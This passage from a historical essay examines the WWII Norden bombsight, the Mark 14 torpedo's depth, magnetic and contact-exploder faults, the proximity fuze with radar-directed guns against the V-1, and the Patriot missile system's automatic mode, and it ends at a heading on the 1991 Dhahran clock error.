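But aiming errors were no longer independent. If 220 bombers fly in 11 formations of 20, there are only 11 separate aims, and when a leader makes a mistake, all 20 bombers in the formation miss. Even with perfect aim, the bombs spread over an area about as large as the formation, which suits a factory or a railway yard better than a target 100 feet across.

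By 1945 the Eighth Air Force was putting up to 60% of its bombs within 1,000 feet of the target. Correll calls this almost four times better than 1943. The percentage did rise by that much, but the implied CEP shrank by a factor of only 2.3. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from using the best operators, because so much else changed over those two years.

German defences weakened enormously. The Eighth Air Force's losses reached 8% of its attacking aircraft in early 1943 and 28% on the Schweinfurt raid that October, but averaged 1.5% over the whole war. American fighters virtually destroyed the German air force in 1944. A bombardier under less threat can hold a straight run for longer and set his sight more carefully.

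The bombers also flew lower, and lower bombing is more accurate. But if error is proportional to height, altitude alone could explain the change only if the average height had dropped from around 21,000 feet to about 9,000, which seems very unlikely for heavy bombers over Germany. The Twentieth Air Force bombed from 4,500 feet lower than the Eighth on average and was no more accurate, which also suggests that altitude was not the only factor. On its high-altitude missions over Japan, it met winds that could add 250 miles an hour to a bomber's ground speed, more than the Norden could compensate for.

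When cloud hid the target, crews aimed by radar, which was much less precise. Reported accuracy for any period therefore depends on the weather and on whether analysts counted the radar missions. Correll does not say whether his 60% includes them. Formations also grew, reaching 1,000 bombers on a single mission by February 1944. By itself, this growth would probably have reduced accuracy, because a larger formation spreads its bombs more widely.

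Faulty sights, by contrast, explain very little of the error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so even if every sight had been as bad as those in the worst batches, with an error of 280 feet, removing that error would have reduced a CEP of 1,350 feet only to about 1,320.

Skill certainly mattered. *Aviation Ordnance* records that ordinary naval crews fell short of the specialists at the proving ground but came close once the autopilot took over the flying. The photographic analysis supports the same conclusion. But combat conditions probably mattered more than any lack of skill, at least in 1943, since a student who had barely passed could bomb much more accurately over a practice range than the average crew did over Germany.

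### Pickle barrels

A popular boast was that American bombardiers could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel from high altitude. Nobody knows who said it first, but Theodore Barth, who ran the Norden company's business side, promoted it energetically. In 1940 he claimed that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target" from 30,000 feet. That year the average Air Corps bombardier missed by 400 feet from 15,000 feet. At the hit rate Army planners assumed for 20,000 feet, about one bomb in 3,700 would land in Barth's square. Drapeau points out that from that height the crosshairs would hide a barrel completely.

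The services released no performance data, so the public could not check such claims. Planners had the practice results, and every student knew his own scores, but neither group knew how the sight would perform in combat because it had not yet been used there. Releasing the prewar test scores would have discredited the pickle-barrel claim without revealing how much worse bombing would become under fire.

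The claim that the Norden could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel persisted for years despite evidence against it. In 1943, the company rented Madison Square Garden and staged an act between circus performances in which a wooden bomb fell into a pickle barrel and a pickle popped out. In August 1945, Major Thomas Ferebee used a Norden to aim the atomic bomb at a bridge in Hiroshima from 30,700 feet, and it exploded 800 feet away.

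## The Mark 14 torpedo and its secret exploder

Unlike student bombardiers, who practised with the real Norden, American submariners had no chance to practise with the most secret part of their main weapon, the Mark 14 torpedo. This was its new exploder, the device that sets off the warhead. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, began work on the exploder in 1922 but did not start issuing it to the fleet until the summer of 1941. In the 21 months after the United States entered the war that December, crews found that their torpedoes ran too deep, exploded too early or hit the target without exploding.

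### What the torpedo did after launch

Before firing, the crew set a course, a speed and a depth. The torpedo then ran by itself for up to 4,500 yards at 46 knots, or almost three minutes. A gyroscope held the course. The depth control measured the water pressure, which rises with depth, and moved the horizontal rudders until the pressure matched the setting.

The Mark 6 exploder could fire on impact or magnetically, without touching the ship. On impact, the shock dislodged a heavy ring, which released a spring-driven firing pin. The pin struck a cap and started a chain of explosions that ended with the warhead. Magnetic firing used a coil. A steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and as the torpedo entered the distorted region, the changing field produced a voltage in the coil. Vacuum tubes amplified the signal, which released the same pin.

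The Bureau wanted magnetic firing because navies had begun to protect the sides of their large warships against torpedoes, but not the bottoms. An explosion under the keel could break a ship's back. With magnetic firing, a torpedo that narrowly missed might also do damage.

### Three faults, each hiding the next

The Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than it was set to run. In the official history, *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, Rowland and Boyd give two main reasons. The Bureau had increased the explosive from 507 to 668 pounds, which changed the torpedo's balance, and it had moved the pressure sensor towards the tail.

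Milford (1996), in a history of US torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League, explains why the sensor's position mattered. Water flowing past a torpedo presses harder than still water on the nose and less hard on parts of the tail. The sensor near the tail therefore read too low a pressure, and the depth control steered the torpedo deeper to compensate. At 45 knots the extra pressure on the nose equals that of 88 feet of depth, so a pressure drop about a tenth as large at the sensor was enough to cause a ten-foot error. The error grows with the square of the speed, so testing a stationary torpedo in a tank does not reveal it.

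The magnetic exploder's performance depended on where in the world the crew used it. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field near a ship. At Newport, Rhode Island, where the Navy designed and tested its torpedoes, the Earth's field slopes steeply, and those changes are sharpest almost directly under the keel. Nearer the magnetic equator, the Earth's field is flatter, and the changes are weaker and less well placed to set off the torpedo under the keel. Some torpedoes exploded as much as 50 feet from the hull, and others passed under it without exploding.

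The contact mechanism had a simpler problem. Its firing pin moved at a right angle to the torpedo's path, so a sudden stop pushed the pin against its guides. According to Milford, the same mechanism worked well in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. At 46.3 knots, the forces in a square hit were almost twice as great and could bend the guides, making the pin stick or miss the cap. A glancing hit was gentler and more often set off the warhead, so the crews who aimed best were the most likely to get a dud.

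As long as the torpedoes ran too deep, many never came close enough to a ship for either mechanism to work, so the exploder escaped suspicion. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set torpedoes ten feet below the target's keel, which in practice meant about 20 feet below it. Sometimes the faults cancelled out, when a torpedo that should have hit a ship's side ran underneath instead and the magnetic exploder damaged the ship anyway.

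Once crews corrected for depth, more torpedoes exploded early. An early explosion looked much like a hit through a periscope, and it destroyed the torpedo before the firing pin could jam. The full extent of the pin fault appeared only after the Navy turned off magnetic firing and every torpedo had to strike its target to explode.

All three faults appeared when crews used the torpedo outside its operating limits: with a heavier warhead, at a higher speed or nearer the equator. The Mark 14 had a slower setting of 31.5 knots, at which the pressure error and the force on the pin would have been less than half as large. Crews used this setting so rarely that the Bureau introduced a version without it. They might have chosen the higher speed anyway, because a slower torpedo gives the target more time to turn away, but nobody could tell them how much the higher speed worsened these two faults.

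### Why peacetime tests missed the faults

On 8 May 1926, Newport's engineers tested the magnetic exploder against an old submarine. Rowland and Boyd write that the first shot sank it, but Alpher's *A New Perspective* describes two shots, one of which ran under the target without exploding. Alpher has an official photograph of each, so his version is probably right. The Navy did not fire another live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a ship before the war. One success in two shots is very weak evidence of reliability, since an exploder that failed three times out of four would still work at least once in 44% of two-shot trials.

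A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. For practice shots, crews therefore replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated to the surface. They also aimed the torpedo to pass under the target, to avoid damaging either the ship or the torpedo, so fleet practice never tested the contact pin. Practice also became a poorer guide to how deep a live torpedo would run, because the Bureau kept making the warhead heavier than the exercise head.

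Fleet practice could not test the magnetic exploder either, because the fleet did not know it existed. The fleet's torpedoes carried the Mark 5, a dummy identical except for the magnetic parts. At Newport, a selected group assembled and tested the real device in seclusion, and even people who worked on it had only a vague idea of the project. The historian Clay Blair writes in *Silent Victory* (1975) that someone wrote a service manual, but "for security reasons" it was "not printed" and was put in a safe. Library catalogues list a 1938 Bureau pamphlet on the upkeep and operation of a later version, so the Bureau does seem to have printed instructions eventually, although the crews still did not have the exploder.

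Newport checked running depth with a recorder inside the torpedo. Like the depth control, the recorder worked by water pressure, and the pressure at both was too low by almost the same amount, so their readings agreed but were wrong. Engineers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as an independent check. But nets hang crooked in a current, so when the two methods disagreed, Newport trusted the recorder.

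The Navy had warnings of all three faults before the war. In 1938, half the torpedoes that a destroyer command fired in practice off Coronado, California, malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their heads in water 90 feet deep. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling. In 1939, Newport reported that the magnetic exploder was firing early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. Newport had also noticed friction on the firing pin in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but torpedoes soon became too fast for the new spring.

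### What the crews reported

The submarine *Sargo* fired 13 torpedoes on its first war patrol, in December 1941, without a hit. Its captain, Tyrell Jacobs, had the magnetic part of the exploder turned off, which got him into considerable trouble. The Bureau sent an expert to investigate. He set the gyroscope backwards in one of the boat's trial torpedoes, but a torpedo officer caught and corrected the error. The expert found nothing wrong with the crew's maintenance or procedures, but his report still blamed them for the failures.

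Such verdicts were common. The Ohio Center for the Book's *Run Silent Run Deep faulty ordnance* (2019) quotes the submarine officer Edward Beach, who recalled that the blame went "without exception" to captains, the teams who aimed the torpedoes and the men who maintained them. Some captains joked that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss".

Tests at Newport in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the Bureau did not tell the submarine commands until 29 April 1942, after confirming the figure early that year. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, then ran his own test. By this time submarines had fired about 800 torpedoes in combat.

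On 20 June 1942, Lockwood's men fired a torpedo through a fishing net. They had filled its exercise head with a salt solution to match the weight of a warhead, according to HistoryNet. The torpedo was set to run at ten feet but cut the net at 25. The next day two more ran 8 and 11 feet too deep. The Bureau criticised his method. Three shots are a crude measurement, but the average error was 11 feet, and even the smallest was twice what the Bureau had admitted. After Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, the Bureau investigated again and told the fleet on 1 August that the error was ten feet.

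The Bureau did not yet know the cause, but crews could now allow for the error, and Rowland and Boyd report that they got good depth performance by doing so. Crews needed to know only the size of the error, which could have been measured years earlier with a few weighted torpedoes and a net.

The argument over early explosions was harder to settle. Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated from combat reports that no more than 2% did. The Bureau proposed several remedies, such as having the exploder arm itself after 700 yards instead of 450. Lockwood, who by then commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, wanted a simple, reliable exploder instead.

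Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to turn off magnetic firing. Milford and *A New Perspective* both date the order to 24 June 1943. Rowland and Boyd give 24 July, which is also the date of the *Tinosa* attack, so they may have confused the two events. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder and now commanded submarines in the South West Pacific, kept magnetic firing in use for at least another five months.

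On 24 July 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* found a very large Japanese tanker. The captain, Lawrence Daspit, stopped it with his first six torpedoes. No escort was in sight, so he moved to a textbook position square to the ship's side and fired nine more. None exploded. He claimed 12 hits from the 15 shots and took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found it in good condition, which suggested that the fault lay in the design rather than in poor manufacture or maintenance. Within a month, the submarine *Haddock* fired 11 torpedoes at a tanker it had already damaged, and none exploded.

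Lockwood's men fired live torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii until one failed, then took the dud apart and found the bent guides. They also dropped warheads without explosive from 90 feet onto steel plates, which they hit at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's speed. In square hits, seven out of ten exploders failed, while glancing hits produced about half as many duds. If the true failure rate for square hits was 70% and all nine of *Tinosa*'s later shots hit squarely, the chance of all nine failing was about 4%. Daspit was unlucky, but his shots failed mainly because he was firing from the angle at which the exploder was least likely to work.

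The Bureau reached the same diagnosis by firing torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay. It favoured a stronger spring, while the staff at Pearl Harbor made the moving parts lighter. The Bureau eventually combined both changes. The first torpedoes with corrected exploders went to sea in September 1943, and by January 1944 the torpedoes were performing well almost everywhere.

### Was secrecy to blame?

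Secrecy did the most harm to the magnetic exploder. Practice torpedoes were already passing under ships, so if the fleet had been allowed to have the exploder, it could have tested it many times at little extra cost. Secrecy probably also complicated the design. The magnetic signal worked a lever that pushed the mechanical ring, and Milford presumes the designers chose this indirect arrangement so that they could issue a dummy without the magnetic parts. The Navy protected very little by keeping the exploder secret, since Britain, Germany and Italy all had their own magnetic exploders before the war.

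The Navy did some testing despite the secrecy. According to Blair, the cruiser *Indianapolis* fired about 100 trial shots near the equator, with a small charge in place of the warhead. These gave the Navy some readings from low latitudes, but it still had not tested the complete weapon there.

Secrecy explains much less about the other faults. The older Mark 10 torpedo, which had no magnetic exploder, ran four feet too deep, and the Bureau announced this only in January 1942, when the torpedo had been in service for more than 25 years. The contact mechanism was part of the dummy exploder that the fleet already had, so crews could have fired it at a cliff in peacetime without revealing anything about the magnetic exploder.

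Money is the usual explanation for these omissions, and Milford thinks it probably played a significant role. A tight budget is a good reason not to sink ships for practice, but the necessary tests were cheap. Four torpedoes cost $40,000, about 0.01% of the Navy's annual budget at the time. At a 70% failure rate, four square hits on a cliff would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one dud. Dropping an exploder from a crane used up no torpedoes, so a tight budget was a poor reason not to do it.

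Newport's monopoly fits all three faults better. From 1923 it was the only place that designed, built and tested American torpedoes, so nobody outside the station was responsible for checking its work. Much of its production knowledge existed only in people's memories or in a foreman's notebook, which later made it hard for new factories to build torpedoes. Milford argues that isolation made Newport arrogant and that its first response to complaints was denial. Secrecy made the isolation worse, but the Navy could have kept the work secret without keeping it in one place. The same Bureau developed its comparably secret gunnery computers with three companies, and it later succeeded with another secret device, the proximity fuze.

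### The German navy's version

German torpedoes had nearly the same faults: poor depth control, an unreliable magnetic exploder and a contact exploder that failed at certain angles. Their peacetime testing was similarly limited. Weapons and Warfare's *HMS Glorious sinking…* reports that the German navy adopted the contact exploder after test-firing it only twice, in 1928. In October 1939 the submarine *U-47* entered the British base at Scapa Flow and sank the battleship *Royal Oak*. *Wolves Without Teeth* (Wright, 2010) recounts that the submarine had to fire seven torpedoes, although its targets were at anchor.

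German commanders turned off magnetic firing much sooner than the Americans did. In October 1939, Karl Dönitz, who led the submarine force, ordered his captains to use only the contact setting, according to Thomas C. Sanger. He lifted the ban when the designers announced a correction, but had to reimpose it when misfires increased. In his war log, reproduced in the U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, he complained that boats had received a new type of exploder "without adequate trial". The Torpedo Inspectorate, which was responsible for the weapon, told him to expect 10% of these exploders not to arm.

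The head of the navy had four senior officers court-martialled, and the court found them guilty. The convictions do not seem to have produced a quick solution. Wright dates the exploder improvements to 1940 but the correction of the depth fault to 1942, more than two years into the war. The US Navy announced its depth error within eight months of entering the war and had dealt with all three faults within 21 months.

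German torpedoes also failed for reasons other than the magnetic exploder. Nedelchev, in *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis*, calls the common belief that the exploder caused every failure only partly true. Wright's chapters on the causes cover poor trials, lax standards for judging them and relations between the torpedo agencies. The German exploders were not public either, so the comparison can't rule out secrecy as a cause. But it suggests that the two navies may have made the same mistakes mainly because they had tested so little.

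### The case for the Bureau

Alpher, whose father worked on later exploders, defends the Bureau in two papers for the Naval Submarine League, though he calls the early Mark 14 a "dismal failure". In *A New Perspective*, he rejects the view that the Bureau was unresponsive or bumbling. His main evidence is a set of manuals from 1944 and 1945 that describe much better exploders. One version of the Mark 6, for example, sent current straight to an electric detonator and needed no firing pin.

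Alpher also credits another new magnetic exploder, the Mark 9, with a decisive part in the last year of the war, including the sinking of the Japanese battleship *Yamato* in April 1945. The preliminary manual for the Mark 9 came out less than a month before the attack. It shows that the exploder existed, but not that it was in the torpedoes that hit *Yamato*, and Alpher acknowledges that many reports do not mention its use. Rowland and Boyd, who worked from the Bureau's files, write that two new magnetic exploders were ready for fleet trials by the end of the war, which suggests that neither was in regular use. Even if the Mark 9 did work well in 1945, that would be little evidence of how the Bureau treated complaints in 1942.

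The evidence the Bureau had at the time is a better defence. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command sent it a report listing over 600 hits and only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. Using the same equipment, some captains hit with more than 60% of their shots and others with less than 10%, which made human error look like the main problem. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to see what a torpedo had done, so many duds must have been recorded as misses.

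The Mark 14 sank ships despite its faults. American submarines sank 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping between December 1941 and August 1943, and the magnetic exploder accounted for some of that, perhaps much of it. Milford adds that the Bureau acted promptly once it understood the contact fault, and that submariners exaggerated when they claimed to have solved all three problems without its help.

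Mixed evidence was a reason to run a test, and the Bureau could have run one at any time. Its own chief, Admiral William Blandy, was less forgiving than Alpher. In 1943 he wrote to Newport that the work then under way, a year and a half into the war, should have been done years before. He wrote that the failure to question the design when no such tests had been done "reflects discredit upon both the Bureau of Ordnance and the Naval Torpedo Station". He ordered that no torpedo device should become standard again until someone had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

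## The proximity fuze and radar-directed guns, secret devices that worked

While the Bureau of Ordnance was defending its torpedo exploder, it was also paying for the proximity fuze, a more complicated secret device that worked. The fuze, a small radio in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell, set off the charge when the shell came close to an aircraft. In the summer of 1944, gun crews in England used it with the new SCR-584 tracking radar and M-9 aiming computer against the V-1, a pilotless German jet aircraft that carried a bomb. The success of these devices shows that complexity and secrecy alone do not make a tool fail.

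### The task the fuze took over

A 5-inch naval shell could bring down an aircraft without hitting it if it burst close by at the right moment. Before the proximity fuze, the crew chose that moment by setting a clockwork fuze, which ran for between 2 and 40 seconds, before firing.

Rowland and Boyd write that the clockwork was generally accurate to a few hundredths of a second. At an illustrative speed of 500 metres per second, a shell travels 15 metres in 0.03 seconds, which may still be close enough. An error of 0.1 seconds misplaces the burst by 50 metres, and the crew could easily add that much. They had to estimate the range, which was the weakest part of naval aiming before radar, and set the fuze by hand. They also had to allow for dead time, the delay between setting the fuze and firing the gun. If a loader took half a second longer than expected, an aircraft approaching at 100 metres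 per second would be 50 metres closer than the crew had allowed for.

The proximity fuze needed no setting. It was a five-tube radio transmitter and receiver that had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle. It sent out continuous radio waves, and the aircraft reflected some of them. As the shell got closer, the reflection grew stronger and combined with the outgoing waves to form a ripple, which the tubes amplified. At about 70 feet (21 metres) the ripple was strong enough to trip an electronic switch. The switch released a stored electric charge into a small detonator, which set off the shell.

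The crew still had to aim, because the fuze corrected only errors along the shell's path. A shell that was 50 metres to one side of the aircraft flew past without exploding.

The fuze also had a minimum range. In the later design, the shock of firing broke a glass capsule of liquid, and the shell's spin forced the liquid between the plates of the battery. The battery produced power only after the shell had travelled 400 or 500 yards, so the fuze didn't work against closer targets. But the battery could be stored indefinitely, whereas the dry batteries in the first fuzes could go flat within three months in the South Pacific.

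### Test-firing the fuze

The hardest part was building a radio that could survive being fired from a gun. The shock was 20,000 times the force of gravity, and the shell then spun almost 500 times a second. Section T, a group of civilian scientists under the physicist Merle Tuve, led the work. Starting in September 1940, researchers dropped small radio tubes onto concrete, whirled them in centrifuges and shot them from a homemade gun. They also learned to fire shells straight up so they could recover the fuzes and see what had broken.

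On 29 January 1942 the developers fired fuzes from a trial assembly line in standard 5-inch shells. At the end of a five-mile flight, 52% went off as intended near the water. The Bureau had set the passing mark at 50%, far below its normal standard, and ordered trial production at once. It reasoned that a fuze that failed half the time would still be far better than a clockwork one. A low passing mark also made more sense for a shell than for a torpedo, since a gun crew could quickly fire another shell. Factory-made fuzes reached 70% a few months later.

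That August the cruiser *Cleveland* fired at radio-controlled aircraft in Chesapeake Bay. The Navy had planned several days of practice, but four proximity bursts destroyed all three available targets on the first day. The trial used real guns, standard shells and flying targets, so it was far more realistic than any test the Navy had done of its torpedo exploder. But it was a weak measurement of the fuze's effectiveness, because there were only three targets and apparently no comparison with clockwork fuzes.

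Testing continued after production began. While the first 5,000 shells were accumulating at a depot in California, the Navy flew samples 3,000 miles to its proving ground every day and fired them. Defense Media Network reports that Section T staff inspected the factories and shut several down because their components were not good enough. Five companies tried to mass-produce the tubes, but only Sylvania made enough good ones, so the Bureau cancelled the other contracts.

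### Tracking and prediction

The fuze helped only if the gun sent its shell within about 21 metres of the target. Mindell's history of automatic control, *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), describes how the SCR-584 radar and the M-9 director aimed guns this accurately.

The SCR-584 radar came from the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It sent out a narrow beam pointed slightly off centre and rotated it 30 times a second. The echo from a target dead ahead stayed equally strong throughout the rotation. If the target was to the left, the echo was stronger whenever the beam pointed left, and motors turned the antenna until the difference disappeared. The radar could follow an aircraft to within a twentieth of a degree, or about 4 metres at a distance of 5 kilometres.

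Bell Telephone Laboratories designed the M-9, an analog computer that represented distances as voltages. It calculated the target's speed from the radar's readings and, like a naval gunnery computer, multiplied it by the shell's time of flight. But the time of flight depends on where the target will be when the shell arrives, which is what the computer had to calculate. The M-9 therefore fed its predicted position back into the calculation of the time of flight until the two were consistent.

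Suppose a V-1 is 6,600 metres away and flying straight at the gun at 160 metres per second, or about 360 miles an hour. To keep the example simple, ignore its height and let the shell average 500 metres per second. A shell would take 13.2 seconds to reach the V-1's present position, so 13.2 is the first guess:

| Assumed time of flight (seconds) | V-1's distance after that time (metres) | Time the shell needs to get there (seconds) |
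|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 4,490 | 9.0 |
| 9.0 | 5,160 | 10.3 |
| 10.3 | 4,950 | 9.9 |
| 9.9 | 5,020 | 10.0 |

The answer settles at 10 seconds and 5,000 metres, which is right because the shell and the V-1 approach each other at 660 metres per second. The M-9 made these corrections continuously rather than in steps. It also had to use the Army's firing tables to allow for how a real shell slows down and drops.

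If the computed speed is 2% too low, the V-1 will be 32 metres from its predicted position after 10 seconds. If it is flying straight at the gun, the error lies along the shell's path, and the proximity fuze compensates for it. But if the V-1 is crossing in front of the gun, the shell can miss by 32 metres and never explode.

Small errors in speed were hard to avoid because the radar echo jumped from one part of an aircraft to another. Averaging the readings smoothed out the jumps, but the longer the average, the more out of date it was. These problems mattered much less against a V-1. Like those of other predictors of the time, the M-9's calculations were based on a target that kept a constant course and height. The V-1 had no pilot and flew straight and level at a steady speed, so it stayed within the computer's operating limits.

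### How good was the M-9?

Government scientists tested the M-9 computer with the Dynamic Tester. This machine turned the computer's input controls as a perfect operator would for an aircraft on a known course, then recorded how far the output was from the correct answer. It could also add noise to the inputs. The tester separated the computer's errors from those of its operators, which ordinary firing practice could not do.

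In its first Army tests, the M-9 prototype did about as well as the existing mechanical computers, or perhaps slightly worse. The Army had already announced an order for 200 in November 1941, before the prototype reached the test site. It did so partly because the maker of the mechanical computers was short of capacity. The Army told the scientists that it would feel compelled to buy the M-9 even if it was not as good as the older model. The tests didn't decide the purchase, but they did improve the product. The scientists paid Bell for better smoothing in the spring of 1942, and the first production models left the factory that October.

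In tests, the SCR-584 radar tracked shells from the Army's 90-millimetre guns and exposed another fault, a significant error in the firing tables. Someone had set up the gears wrongly on the calculating machine that produced them. The error was already built into every Sperry M-7 mechanical computer, but Bell could still correct it in the M-9. A gun crew would have had little chance of tracing its misses to this error.

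### What was left for the crew

The SCR-584's crew chose the target and set its range by matching a marker on the screen to the target's echo. The antenna then followed the target automatically, and power drives pointed the guns. The crew worked in a dark, air-conditioned trailer. Operators of an earlier radar had sat outside on its rotating platform, where sunlight hid the faint screen and cold hands made it hard to tune. When crews tracked by eye instead of radar, they kept telescopes on the target and the M-9 calculated where to aim the guns.

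These jobs were simpler than the ones they replaced, but they still took practice. When the Navy tried an early gunnery radar with its standard aiming equipment in September 1941, one of the scientists watching called the firing "entirely wild" and thought the crew probably lacked training. In England, according to Weapons and Warfare, gunners trained vigorously before they took the new radar and computers into action. Section T also sent people to the fronts to teach crews to use the fuze.

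### Results at sea

The cruiser *Helena* first used the fuze in combat on 5 January 1943 and brought down a Japanese dive bomber with its second salvo. That year the Navy fired 36,370 anti-aircraft rounds from its 5-inch guns. About a quarter had proximity fuzes, but those rounds accounted for 51% of the aircraft shot down.

Proximity-fuzed shells made up 25 percent of the rounds and accounted for 51 percent of the aircraft brought down, while clockwork-fuzed shells made up 75 percent of the rounds and accounted for 49 percent of the aircraft. The ratio of aircraft share to round share was 2.04 for proximity fuzes and 0.65 for clockwork ones, so a proximity shell was about three times as likely to bring down an aircraft. Rowland and Boyd say that later improvements raised the advantage to about four to one.

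These are combat records rather than an experiment. The Navy sent the first fuzes to ships it expected to see action soon, and those ships may have had better crews or radar. Crews may also have saved the new shells for easier targets, or for more dangerous ones. Still, a threefold difference over tens of thousands of rounds is probably too large for these factors to explain entirely.

Rowland and Boyd also compare the 5-inch proximity shell with the 40-millimetre shell, which had to hit the aircraft to explode. They give the proximity shell a target area of 3,000 square feet around an aircraft and the 40-millimetre shell 60 square feet, a ratio of 50 to 1. But they say the proximity shell goes off within 60 or 70 feet of an aircraft, and a circle of that radius covers at least 11,000 square feet. They may have confused the radius with the diameter, so the count of aircraft shot down is better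 evidence.

### The V-1 summer

V-1s began to hit London in mid-June 1944. In the first weeks, anti-aircraft guns stopped only about one in six and needed an average of 2,500 shells for each, according to The National Interest's *Cruise Missile Defense 101*. More guns arrived, and by 28 June Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, had 363 heavy and 522 light ones in action, according to his report, which The London Gazette later printed. But friendly fighters were chasing V-1s through the same airspace, which made it harder for the gunners to fire.

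In mid-July the British moved about 500 heavy guns to the coast, where they could engage the V-1s over the sea. In the last month of the campaign, the share of engaged V-1s that the guns destroyed rose from 24% in the first week to 79% in the last week. On the final day of large-scale attacks, only 4 of 104 V-1s reached London, though fighters and barrage balloons stopped some of the others.

The guns' move to the coast can't alone explain the rise from 24% to 79%, because it happened before that month began. The move did give the gunners a clearer field of fire, and the crews may have needed a few weeks to settle in. Meanwhile, the proportion of shells with proximity fuzes was rising. SCR-584 radars and new computers had been arriving since late June, and crews were getting better at using them.

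The Navy's figures give a rough idea of how much the fuze could have contributed. In the first week of that month, 76% of the engaged V-1s survived. If one proximity shell was as effective as three clockwork ones, and each shell had an independent chance of success, switching entirely from clockwork to proximity fuzes would have cut survival to 0.76³, or 44%. If it was as effective as four, survival would have fallen to 0.76⁴, or 33%. The guns would then have destroyed 56% to 67% of the engaged V-1s, up from 24%, which accounts for most but not all of the improvement. The real contribution was smaller if crews were already firing some proximity shells in the first week.

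But the fuze may have been worth more than this when used with the SCR-584 and M-9. It only helps shells that pass close to the target, so it is more valuable when the aim is better, and good aim achieves less if the shell bursts at the wrong time. The credit therefore can't be divided between them by a single percentage. When the Germans attacked Antwerp with V-1s later that year, gunners using proximity fuzes first doubled and then tripled the results they had achieved with clockwork fuzes, which is close to the naval ratio.

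Better recruits are a less likely explanation. General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, wrote in a despatch printed by The London Gazette in 1947 that he had to give up men fit for the infantry and replace them with less fit ones while his batteries were fighting the V-1s. Hill warned in a summing-up printed by the Gazette in 1948 that gunners and fighters attracted attention "perhaps unduly", since victory had depended on thousands of people in every kind of unit.

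### What the secrecy cost

Most of the factory workers who assembled the fuze did not know its importance, and many of their bosses knew little more. Officials gave instructions by word of mouth where they could, and classified even the word "proximity". They called the device the VT fuze. Rowland and Boyd say that this stood for "variable time", but according to the U.S. Navy's *VT Fuzes for Projectiles and Spin Stabilized Rockets* (1946), the letters meant nothing and were used only to label shipments and stock cards without revealing the secret.

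The most restrictive precaution was a ban on firing the fuze over land, where the enemy might recover a dud. The Allies made an exception for the V-1s but otherwise kept the ban until the autumn of 1944. American factories had delivered almost two million fuzes by the end of 1943, but the US Army, which had asked for them late that year, first fired them at German troops in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge. Shells that burst above the ground made foxholes nearly useless as cover. Prisoners and American generals agreed that the effect was terrible, but we can't tell from their testimony how many lives an earlier start would have saved or taken.

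The ban was reasonable, because a captured fuze might have shown the Germans how to jam it or how to build one for use against Allied bombers. They did neither, which Rowland and Boyd credit to secrecy. The difficulty of making the fuzes may have mattered as much, since four of the five American companies that tried to mass-produce the tubes had failed. The secrecy continued long after the war, and according to NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, the main technical report on the related fuzes for bombs and rockets stayed classified until 1960.

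None of this hid the fuze's faults from the people who could correct them. The scientists knew the failure rate from the start because they kept firing fuzes from guns, and the proving ground was separate from the factories whose work it checked. The fleet also used the real fuze regularly from January 1943, whereas it had never been allowed to practise with the torpedo exploder. Gunners could see whether a shell burst beside the aircraft without knowing that there was a radio inside it.

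## The Patriot missile system, 1991 and 2003

The crew of a Patriot, an air defence missile system that the US Army introduced in 1984, can let a computer choose targets, whereas gun crews who fired proximity-fuzed shells chose their own. In February 1991, a timing error in the software kept a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia from firing at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing all three men on board.

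### From detection to firing

A battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers, and six batteries usually make up a battalion. The radar sends out pulses, and an object that reflects them appears on the crew's screens. From the object's speed, the computer works out where it should be next. The radar then processes echoes only from the range gate, a limited area around that point. Finding the object there confirms the track.

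Next, the computer uses the object's flight path and other characteristics to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles threaten the battery because they home in on radar signals. The battery also uses a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, or its equipment may be broken.

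The next step depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the crew's decision, but no missile launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it will fire if the crew hesitates. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing: operators have few chances to influence an engagement, although they can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

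Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley took part in early studies suggesting that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army initially instructed crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step of the defence, so crews switched to automatic mode when Iraq launched Scuds in 1991.

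### The clock error at Dhahran

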